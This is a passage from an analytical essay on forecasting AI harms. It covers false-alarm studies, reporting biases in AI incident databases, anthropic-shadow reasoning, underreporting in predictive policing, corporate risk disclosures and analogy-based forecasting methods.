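Each side is probably right about different systems. Quiggin accepts that some systems, such as satellite navigation, needed repair. He objects to cases like that of a government body on whose board he sat, which mainly produced reports but was advised to check even its microwave ovens. Umpleby believes the repairs averted serious disruption to world trade, but acknowledges that fewer embedded chips were vulnerable than people had feared. Nobody yet knows how much of the $500 billion was well spent, because almost nobody published a peer-reviewed evaluation. The Australian Senate retrospectively approved A$12 billion of spending in a five-page report.

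The same uncertainty affects forecasts of AI harm, since discrimination law may have reduced the harm recorded from credit scoring. But some warnings are wrong, so a forecaster can't assume that someone averted a disaster whenever little harm followed a warning.

### Counting false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how many warnings about health and the environment had been wrong. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist.

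| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precautions could create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The clearest of the four false alarms is the American swine flu programme of 1976. A new strain of flu had infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, killing one, and it resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people. It stopped after reports of 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, six fatal, which occurred at a higher rate among vaccinated people. The virus did not return anywhere in the world that winter, so American vaccinations can't be the reason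 it stayed away. There is no equally clear test of whether preventive work averted harm from the year 2000 bug.

The other false alarms led to a 1977 rule requiring warning labels on saccharin, long delays in approving food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease did as much damage as it had the year before.

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, most of them taken from a handful of works arguing that regulators overreact. Only 4, or about 5%, met a strict test for a false alarm. Because the 88 cases are not a sample of all warnings, these figures can't support the conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Hansen and Tickner also suspect that some companies routinely dismiss real risks as scares. This would add mistaken accusations and lower the 5% further, without making false alarms any rarer.

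The share also depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. Without the unresolved cases, four false alarms and 28 real risks remain, and the share rises to 12.5%. Adding the 11 unregulated alarms to the false ones makes it 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is probably too high, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. But leaving out all 11 excludes scares that did damage without any regulation. Health agencies never restricted the MMR vaccine, for example, yet fear of autism led some British parents to refuse it.

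Proving that something is safe is also harder than proving that it is dangerous. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Many harmless products may therefore remain in the unresolved category indefinitely.

Fears about new media are especially likely to stay unresolved. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) uses this example to introduce a pattern that has repeated with television, video games and social media. The public worries about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the previous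 panic. Before they can settle the question, a newer technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

On Orben's account, people would worry about a new technology whether or not it was dangerous, but most of Hansen and Tickner's cases turned out to be real risks or remain unresolved. These findings are compatible because a predictable panic can still be about a real harm. Together they suggest that public alarm is weak evidence of harm. If people raised the alarm about 90% of harmful technologies and 60% of harmless ones, an alarm would raise the estimated chance of serious harm only from 10% to about 14%. The old panic about radio is also weak evidence that chatbots are safe, since it faded without anyone establishing that radio had done no harm.

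### From a harm to a database entry

Much of the evidence on recent AI harms comes from incident databases, which compile reports mainly from the news. Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-step reporting funnel that a harm must pass through before it appears in a database. The examples in this table use a hypothetical welfare office whose software wrongly stops someone's payments.

| Step | What has to happen | How the case could drop out |
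|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | The claimant assumes the decision was correct |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The letter doesn't mention software |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Staff correct the error by phone and keep no notes |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | The claimant would rather not talk to a journalist |
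| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the story |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article describes a pattern, not an event |

Differences at each step multiply. If 90% of cases of one kind of harm pass each of six steps, 53% reach the database (0.9⁶). If 50% of cases of another kind pass each step, fewer than 2% do (0.5⁶). The database would then contain 34 entries about the first kind for every entry about the second, even if both were equally common.

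Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking users of consumer products tend to enter the record, while slow, diffuse harms tend not to. Some groups of victims are also less likely than others to appear in it. Deliberate attacks are hard to count because attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trajectory of either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams because they lacked this information.

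The databases' methods also affect the count. By 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions, mostly after coming across an article by chance, so the database can miss most harms. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically and groups articles published within four days of each other, so it can count later coverage of an old incident as a new one.

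For a count of reports, the formula for total harm needs a third factor:

number of reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

Chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm show how much a change in the share of harms reported can affect incident counts. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that exposure tripled while harm per exposure fell by about 44%. If those estimates are right, the share of harms reported must have risen about 3.6-fold, since 3 × 0.56 × 3.6 is about 6, and the sixfold rise in entries is misleading as a measure of harm per exposure.

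Half of the 12 entries describe safety tests or general warnings. Counting only the entries about individual people gives a rise from two to six, which would require the share reported to have risen about 1.8-fold. Both calculations are subject to the weaknesses of the underlying estimates. A constant reporting share would cancel out when comparing years, so a trend can be reliable even when the totals are far too low. Assuming a constant share is risky with AI, because press attention has changed so quickly.

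Incident databases also tend to miss harms that build up gradually, because they define an incident as a single event. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and warn that harms such as a gradual loss of critical thinking are unlikely to appear. They found that most of the incidents hurt people other than the system's user. This may reflect the harm generative AI actually causes, but it could also arise because private harms, such as a damaging conversation with a chatbot, are reported less often than public ones, such as a fake video of a politician.

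Their coding may also have exaggerated some harms. When a report left it unclear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst. For example, one report described a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they treated the decision as a mistake.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Extinction would leave nobody to report it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people underestimate the risk of the worst disasters. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it if it happens.

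Imagine 1,000 planets in that position. On 500 there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and 50 of those planets still have inhabitants afterwards. Of the 550 inhabited planets, only 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. In general, the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

where P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it. As Q approaches zero, so does the share. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

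Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it ignores a piece of evidence, which is that humanity has survived for so long. To see why this matters, imagine a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% in every period, and a million calm ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods, the averages would be:

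| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Among inhabited planets, 39% of the dangerous ones have had exactly one eruption in 11 periods, compared with 10% of the calm ones. Ćirković and colleagues worry about this effect, since such a record is typical of a dangerous planet that got lucky. But far more calm planets still have inhabitants, so among inhabited planets with that record, calm ones outnumber dangerous ones by about 72 to 1. Someone who finds one eruption in 11 periods should therefore believe the lower rate, which is also the rate in the record.

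The disagreement is about whether people can treat their own survival as evidence. A forecaster who takes survival for granted would compare only the 39% with the 10%, and would judge the dangerous rate about four times as likely as the calm one. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have found the Earth lifeless, so the Earth's long survival is clearly evidence for him. People on Earth have the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach a different conclusion.

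This argument is persuasive, but it depends on assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence that philosophers still dispute. The argument makes little difference to forecasts about AI. Ćirković and colleagues focus on natural hazards and note that deep history seldom provides information about human-made ones. If Thomas is right, forecasters needn't discard the zero-extinctions estimate for past inventions just because nobody could have observed an extinction, though the estimate still has other weaknesses.

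### Listing the cases before the outcomes

The most general correction is to list the cases before looking at what happened to them, as the researcher in Thomas's example could have done by choosing people in their youth. For welfare software, someone could list every fraud-scoring system that a group of governments bought in 2015, using purchasing records, then trace each one, including those that officials cancelled. This would address selection on the outcome and the survivorship effect. It would require complete purchasing records, a single definition of serious harm, and as much access to the obscure systems as to the notorious ones.

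If tracing every system costs too much, a large enough random sample from the list would also work. Finding no serious harm in 40 randomly chosen systems would rule out only rates of serious harm above about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

Researchers could also correct an existing set of studies by weighting each case. In the example of 1,000 technologies, each harmful one in the literature would count as 1 ÷ 0.8 and each harmless one as 1 ÷ 0.1, which restores the true totals of 100 and 900. But to calculate those weights, researchers need to know how many technologies went unstudied, which again requires a full list.

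Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of unreported cases by comparing two incomplete lists. If one list has 60 cases, another has 50, and 30 appear on both, the second list includes half the cases on the first. If it also includes half of all cases, the total is about 100. The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. AI incident databases break this assumption because they draw on much of the same news coverage, so the estimate would be too low. For common or private harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of the people exposed and data from the companies that run the systems.

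Estimating how much harm a precaution prevented requires evidence of what happens without it. A government could introduce a safeguard in randomly chosen regions first and compare them with the rest, as long as the effects didn't spread between regions. Companies could publish test results from before and after each repair, which would have helped settle the argument over how much harm the year 2000 bug repairs prevented.

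No one would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, but developers could at least list the smaller failures of control that people survive and witness.

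## Whose experiences are counted

Even if developers listed every failure they noticed, they would miss harms that only the victims knew about. The public record of those harms comes mostly from journalists, who hear from some people far more often than from others.

### Gaps in the incident databases

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 905 entries in May 2024. The United States accounted for 46.9% of the entries, Britain for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. An entry's country can be where the incident originated, so the number of American AI companies explains part of the American share. It doesn't explain why Britain had 59 entries while India, with about 20 times as many people, had 21. Indians may have encountered fewer AI systems per person than Britons did, but that difference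 was probably smaller than the roughly 60-fold gap in entries per person.

When the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, four named contributors had submitted nearly half of them. The eight news outlets it drew on most, led by the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times, all publish in English. Some contributors use translation software to search foreign news, but they could easily miss a harm that only a Tamil or Swahili newspaper covers.

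Incident records can also leave out children's own accounts. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, rather than from a child. About a third of the incidents (447) involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation, while 79 involved compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that dependency is the smaller problem, because it builds up in private and rarely produces an event that anyone would report.

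Some victims never use the product that harms them, so a survey of its users would miss them. In 2023, for example, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school.

### What companies tell investors

Company records could fill some of these gaps. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies that had supplied or used the systems. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing.

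Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They never disclosed it for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's owner, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but no risk in Alphabet's filings matched that harm. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harm to the public seldom gives any one person a legal claim, so it costs the company little. They couldn't test this because they had data on disclosures but not on costs.

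The share of incidents whose risk type was undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in early 2026, but for social harms it was still 96% since 2024. Companies reported the incident in fewer than 2% of cases.

These figures probably understate the problem. The incidents came from databases built largely on news coverage, so the comparison missed harms that no journalist reported. It also left out firms that do not file with the American regulator, and about three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents the researchers first collected involved no company that does. One of the omitted firms, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet.

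Organisations may also receive more substantial responses to incidents than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found tentative evidence of this in a study of 962 incidents, only 48 of which had a formal response on record. An investigation gives forecasters a much fuller record than a blog post does.

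### Equal harm, unequal records

Small disadvantages at each step of the reporting funnel compound into a large one. Suppose welfare software wrongly stops payments to 10,000 fluent English speakers and 10,000 people who speak little English. A fluent speaker's case has a 70% chance of passing each of the six steps, and a case from the other group has a 40% chance.

| Cases remaining after | Fluent English speakers | People who speak little English |
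|---|---|---|
| The harm itself | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Detection | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Attribution | 4,900 | 1,600 |
| Recording | 3,430 | 640 |
| Disclosure | 2,401 | 256 |
| Capture | 1,681 | 102 |
| Scope | 1,176 | 41 |

About 12% of the harms to fluent speakers reach the database (0.7⁶), compared with 0.4% of the harms to claimants who speak little English (0.4⁶). The database therefore contains nearly 29 times as many harms to fluent speakers, although both groups suffer the same number. A forecaster who relied on it would conclude that the software was almost harmless to people who speak little English.

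Improving one step would not close the gap. If a multilingual hotline raised the chance of disclosure from 40% to 70%, the database would hold 72 of these cases instead of 41, but it would still hold 16 times as many from fluent speakers. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for any group.

### Crime reports in Bogotá

Police data have the same problem. Makers of predictive policing software often say they avoid bias by using victims' reports instead of arrests. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, to test that claim and estimate how much the problem matters.

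The city's chamber of commerce asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had reported it to the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime at those rates, deleted the unreported crimes, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model predicted which 50 one-kilometre squares would have the most crime.

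| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims in six months | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who told the police | 13% | 28% |
| Residents who reported a crime | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Predicted hot spots, as a share of the true number | 20% | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest share of victims in the city, but few of them went to the police, so the model treated the district as far safer than it was. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, a square needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. The missing reports caused these errors, since the same model chose about the right number of squares in each district when it learned from all crimes, and a much simpler model made similar mistakes with the incomplete data. The bias also doesn't require a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols had no effect on the data.

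An obvious correction is to divide each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but the model still often chose the wrong squares because a larger share of crimes went unreported in some squares than in others. Fixing that would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a tool that flags unusual reporting by comparing an area's crime records with those of similar areas, but it can't estimate how much crime is missing.

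Forecasters can't assume that poor or minority communities report less crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where attacker and victim were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Police can also fail to record a crime that someone has reported. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes an area where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class. People in racially mixed communities there were less willing to complain.

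The Bogotá simulation used invented crimes and left out any deterrent effect of patrols, but the error it exposes doesn't depend on those details. A forecaster who relies on AI incident counts makes the same error when they mistake a low reporting rate for a low number of harms. Collecting more incidents from the same sources would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong answer. If a regulator then inspected only the systems with the most reported incidents, it would also create a feedback loop. Bogotá had a survey to check the police data against, but nothing comparable seems to exist for AI harms in general.

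### Whom people believe

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways people's knowledge goes to waste. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Women had this difficulty with sexual harassment before the term came into use in the 1970s.

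An AI harm can go unrecorded because the person harmed can't describe it or because nobody believes them. For example, someone who has never heard of automated fraud scoring will struggle to describe what it did to them, and a caseworker who trusts the software may not believe them even if they manage to.

As a graduate student, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software didn't register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. That experience couldn't show how common the failure was, but she used it to decide what to measure in *Gender Shades*.

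At the National Academies workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson said that communities with high crime rates were also among the first to identify problems with predictive policing software. Andrea Headley, another speaker, added that people often undervalue residents' experiences as evidence.

In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2024), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender draw the stronger conclusion that policy should rest on research into existing harms, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers. They argue that talk of extinction diverts regulators towards imaginary problems.

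There is much better evidence for existing harms. But Hanna and Bender's case against worrying about future ones relies partly on their view that language models can't reason. AI's progress since 2024 has made that view untenable. People whom AI has already harmed also can't testify about abilities that no system had at the time, so the victim of a false face match could not have warned of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

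In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that waiting for harm is a mistake when a technology is improving fast, could spread quickly, might turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. He asks what hazards would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered today's institutions, but he doesn't try to predict the overall outcome.

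Lazar's main example is algorithmic discrimination. He thinks it has done less damage than the research literature gave reason to fear because researchers warned about it early. This is plausible, but he doesn't compare the outcome with what would have happened without the warnings, so the claim is as hard to test as the value of repairs for the year 2000 bug. *Gender Shades*, one of the best-known of those warnings, tested products that were already on sale. People whom a technology has already failed can be a good source of information about hazards to consider when using Lazar's method.

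### Who forecasts

Forecasting panels rarely seem to seek out people harmed by algorithms. The 2022 tournament on extinction risk recruited AI experts and superforecasters. Some participants may also have lost a loan or a job because of a faulty algorithm, but there seems to be no public count of such members for any major panel.

The closest available figures come from a consultation in which Mengesha and colleagues interviewed or took written answers from 42 professionals while designing their method for tracking AI harm. Their breakdown of participants has no category for people harmed by AI. Ten participants worked in consulting or independently, seven in finance, seven in civil society, six in universities and five in government. The other seven worked in AI testing, healthcare, the media and technology.

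This matters most when a panel chooses its questions. Scoring can show that a forecaster is overconfident, but a panel with an excellent record could still miss a harm that nobody thought to ask about, and scoring wouldn't detect the omission.

### Whether marginalised groups are harmed first

The four technologies provide mixed evidence for the claim, often made by critics of AI, that its harms reach marginalised groups first and everyone else later. If this were reliably true, forecasters could treat those groups' complaints as an early warning for the whole population.

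| Technology | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Black and Hispanic borrowers had lower average scores | Errors in credit files affected people throughout the population |
| Predictive policing | Heavily policed neighbourhoods came first, and software now flags ordinary drivers | The newer systems belong to different agencies and work differently |
| Facial recognition | Most people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the US are Black | Police scanned a Super Bowl crowd as early as 2001 |
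| Social media | The Rohingya suffered the worst violence | Facebook began at Harvard, and its users in Myanmar came a decade later |

In these cases, marginalised people usually suffered the worst harm, but they were not always the first to be harmed.

Which groups a technology harms first may depend on who decides to use it. Police forces and welfare offices can impose a system on people who have little power to refuse it. Consumer products tend to reach people with money or connections first. The first person recorded as dying in a self-driving car, in 2016, was a Tesla owner. If so, welfare claimants would be the people to ask about fraud-scoring software, while early subscribers would be the first to encounter problems with a new AI assistant. People who get a consumer product later may still have less protection, as Facebook's users in Myanmar did.

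Four technologies chosen for their harms can't settle the question, and the dates may be misleading. If harms to marginalised people take longer to be recorded, they will seem to have begun later than they did. Researchers who look specifically for discrimination create the opposite bias, because they find harms to minorities that nobody has looked for in other groups.

### Listening at scale

One remedy is to collect accounts that people have already published. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 posts that seemed to describe AI harms or worries about them, and sorted these posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

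The results included harms that expert lists tend to overlook, such as opaque pay algorithms for delivery drivers and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. Posts about such grief surged within days after OpenAI replaced a popular model in August 2025. But Rowe and colleagues' categories fully covered only 13 of the 24 risks on a list compiled by experts at MIT. They missed three, including the concentration of power, because people on Reddit mostly wrote about their own lives.

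The count of 575,000 is a poor measure of harm. About 45% of the posts expressed general frustration with a product, often alongside another complaint. The researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had kept and found that 30% did not describe an AI harm. They also checked 50 rejected posts and found one that did. If that rate held for all the rejected posts, the search missed about 100,000 posts describing harm, but one post is weak evidence for the rate.

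Reddit also over-represents young, male, American and highly educated people. The method can find harms sooner than news reports do, but it would reveal little about harms to Indian farmers or to the girls in Almendralejo. Rowe and colleagues, who did the work at Google, acknowledge the skew and recommend applying their method to forums in other languages.

Community reporting would target the missing groups. Legal aid offices, trade unions and local associations could help people recognise an automated decision, keep evidence of it and report it in their own language. In the welfare example, suppose this raised the chance of passing each of the attribution, recording and disclosure steps from 40% to 70%. The database would then hold about 220 cases involving people who speak little English instead of 41, and the gap with fluent speakers would shrink from 29-fold to about fivefold.

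Recorded harm would also have risen fivefold with no change in the software. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a model of crime policy in Bolivia, tracks crimes and reports separately because people who trust the police more may report more even if crime stays the same. Anyone who launches a community reporting scheme should measure reporting rates before and after. Otherwise, an increase in reporting will look like an increase in harm to the groups the scheme helps.

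In participatory forecasting, people affected by a technology would help choose the questions and make forecasts alongside experts. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes forecasts of AI harm more accurate. Organisers could find out by randomly assigning affected people to some panels but not others and scoring every panel's forecasts against later surveys. Involving affected people would probably improve the questions more than the probabilities. Someone who has wrongly lost a welfare benefit may know exactly how the error happened but not how many other people it affected.

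### From testimony to a rate

Volunteered accounts can show that a harm exists but, as sceptics point out, not how often it occurs, because the people who come forward are not a random sample. Neither half a million Reddit posts nor the 15 known wrongful arrests can therefore establish a rate.

Proof that a harm exists can still be valuable when the record is empty. In the welfare example, suppose the database had no cases from either group. If each harm to a fluent English speaker had a 12% chance of reaching the database, a forecaster could rule out more than about 24 such harms at the 95% confidence level. For people who speak little English, the limit would be about 730. One credible account from that group would show that at least one harm had occurred, which the forecaster couldn't learn from the database.

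Researchers can also estimate a rate from testimony if they choose whom to ask. The Bogotá survey relied entirely on people's own accounts of crimes, but it could produce percentages because the chamber of commerce selected residents at random, including those who had nothing to report. A survey of people subject to automated decisions could do the same if the researchers recruited in several languages and asked about specific events, such as a stopped payment or a refused application.

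Such a survey would still miss harms that people don't know about. A welfare claimant may know that a payment stopped but not whether software stopped it. To find these harms, researchers would need permission to check case files with claimants, as the Federal Trade Commission's study did with credit reports.

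## What the four cases share, and a forecast built from them

Random-sample surveys could eventually supply rates for many AI harms, but no one has run them yet. The case histories of credit scoring, predictive policing, facial recognition and social media mostly contain dates and lists of victims. The social media dates in this table are for harm to teenagers' mental health.

| | Credit scoring | Predictive policing | Facial recognition | Social media |
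|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1968 | 2009 | 2001 for live cameras, 2012 for police searches | 2011 |
| Wide use | End of the 1970s | About 2013 | By 2016 for US police searches | By 2009 |
| First measurement | 2007 for unequal scores, 2012 for file errors | 2016 | 2002 for accuracy in tests, none for wrongful arrests | 2016 in adults, 2022 in students |
| First binding remedy | 1970, national law | 2020, one city | 2019, one city | 2021, British code |
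| Who bore the worst documented harm | Black and Hispanic borrowers, people with thin files | People police singled out, residents of heavily policed areas | Black Americans, Uyghurs | Vulnerable students, the Rohingya |
| Direction of harm per exposure | Unknown for wrongful refusals, though fewer adults lack a score | Unknown | Fewer errors per comparison, unknown for wrongful arrests | Unknown |

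### What recurs and what varies

In all four cases, researchers measured the harm only after the technology was in wide use, if they measured it at all. The delay was about three years for predictive policing, seven for social media and nearly thirty for unequal credit scores. A 2002 test measured the accuracy of facial recognition before it was in wide use, but didn't measure wrongful arrests.

Warnings came much earlier than measurements. Three of the technologies drew a prominent warning before they were widely used, and social media drew one about two years afterward. The worst documented harm also fell mostly on people with little say over the system, although the students whom Facebook made unhappy had usually chosen to join it.

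The cases differ most in whether the law or the technology came first. Congress regulated credit files in 1970 and lending discrimination in 1974, before most large lenders used scores, but police forces had used crime forecasts for about seven years before any city banned them. The time from first warning to first binding remedy was two years for credit files, seven for police face searches, ten for social media and eleven for predictive policing. The figure for police face searches is 18 years instead of seven if counted from the 2001 warning.

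### Forecasting what happens once harm exists

All four technologies are in the table because they did harm, so they can't show how likely a new technology is to do harm. They may still help forecast what follows once harm occurs, such as how long a remedy takes, who suffers most and how institutions respond.

Selection can still distort the estimate of delay, because harms that last for years attract more attention than harms that officials fix quickly. Suppose ten harms last two years and ten last ten years, so the average delay is six years. If researchers study one of the short-lived harms and five of the long-lived ones, the average in their studies is 8.7 years. The delays in the table may be too long for the same reason. But harms that nobody noticed never received a remedy, and leaving them out makes the delays look too short.

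Including cases that went well would reduce the first bias. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons from tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented what they knew. It also draws on seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation, which it describes as cases where rules supported both innovation and public trust. It doesn't assume that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives or will follow the same path.

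The four cases give firmer support to the forecast that people who can't refuse an AI system imposed on them will probably bear the worst of its errors. They also suggest that the first rule made in response to a harm will often be narrow, and that organisations may abandon a product before any law makes them, as the Los Angeles and Chicago police did.

Some uses of history don't require a frequency. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and concluded that these comparisons can help people think through strategy, warn them about approaches that failed and widen the range of policies they consider, even when the technologies differ substantially. The history of social media can serve all three purposes for AI without supplying a probability.

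### Structured analogies

People who forecast from analogies tend to stop at the first one that supports what they already think. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, officials relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

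Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure that makes this mistake harder:

1. An organiser writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes where feasible.
2. The organiser recruits experts, ideally at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible.
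4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The organiser turns these answers into a forecast with a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a stand-off between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and offered experts three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts chose an outcome directly, while others worked through their analogies first. The table gives average accuracy across the conflicts.

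| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Expert recalled only one analogy | 38% |
| Expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Expert recalled two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The last figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper of the same title reports 22 cases in which an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the fixed rule applied to the same analogies was right 45% of the time. Experts with more years in conflict management did no better than others, and neither did those who discussed the problem with colleagues.

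Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and they tested only eight conflicts. They also moved experts who couldn't think of any analogy into the unaided group, which could have made analogies look better by leaving only well-informed experts in the analogies group. But the experts they moved did slightly better than the rest of the unaided group, so moving them didn't create the gap. An expert who recalls two good analogies may still know more about the conflict than one who recalls none.

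The procedure should help forecast AI harms mainly by stopping a forecaster from relying on a single comparison, such as social media. If direct experience matters as much as the experiment suggests, a panel on automated decisions should include people who have built credit models or challenged a false facial recognition match. Unlike a pay dispute, though, many AI harms don't end within months in one of a few recognisable ways.

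### Weighting cases by similarity

Green and Armstrong's rule uses one analogy from each expert and ignores the rest. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, suggest using every case and giving the more similar ones more weight:

probability = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights

Each past case has an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. One of their examples is a patient who wants to know the chance that an operation will succeed. Suppose the surgeon has operated on three people. The person most like the patient recovered and has a weight of 3, the second didn't recover and has a weight of 2, and the third recovered and has a weight of 1. The estimate is (3 + 0 + 1) ÷ 6, or 67%.

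With equal weights, the formula gives the ordinary base rate. If exact matches get a weight of 1 and all other cases get 0, it gives the base rate in a narrower class. Choosing a reference class therefore becomes a matter of choosing weights, and a forecaster can give a case partial weight instead of including or excluding it.

*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) derived the formula from the condition that the probability based on two sets of records together must lie between the probabilities based on each set alone. If one hospital's records suggest a 60% chance of success and another's suggest 80%, pooling the records shouldn't produce 90%.

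Gilboa and colleagues would estimate the weights from the data rather than choose them by taste. They would predict each past case from the others and keep the weights that produce the smallest squared errors. This could work for a database of several hundred operations. With only four technologies, very different sets of weights would fit equally well, so the forecaster has to choose them by judgement.

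Gilboa and colleagues point out that the formula can't follow a trend, which matters for AI. If the rate of some event was 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% at four successive levels of a risk factor, most people would guess 50% at the fifth, but a weighted average of those rates can't exceed 40%. The formula would likewise miss a steady change in how fast lawmakers act.

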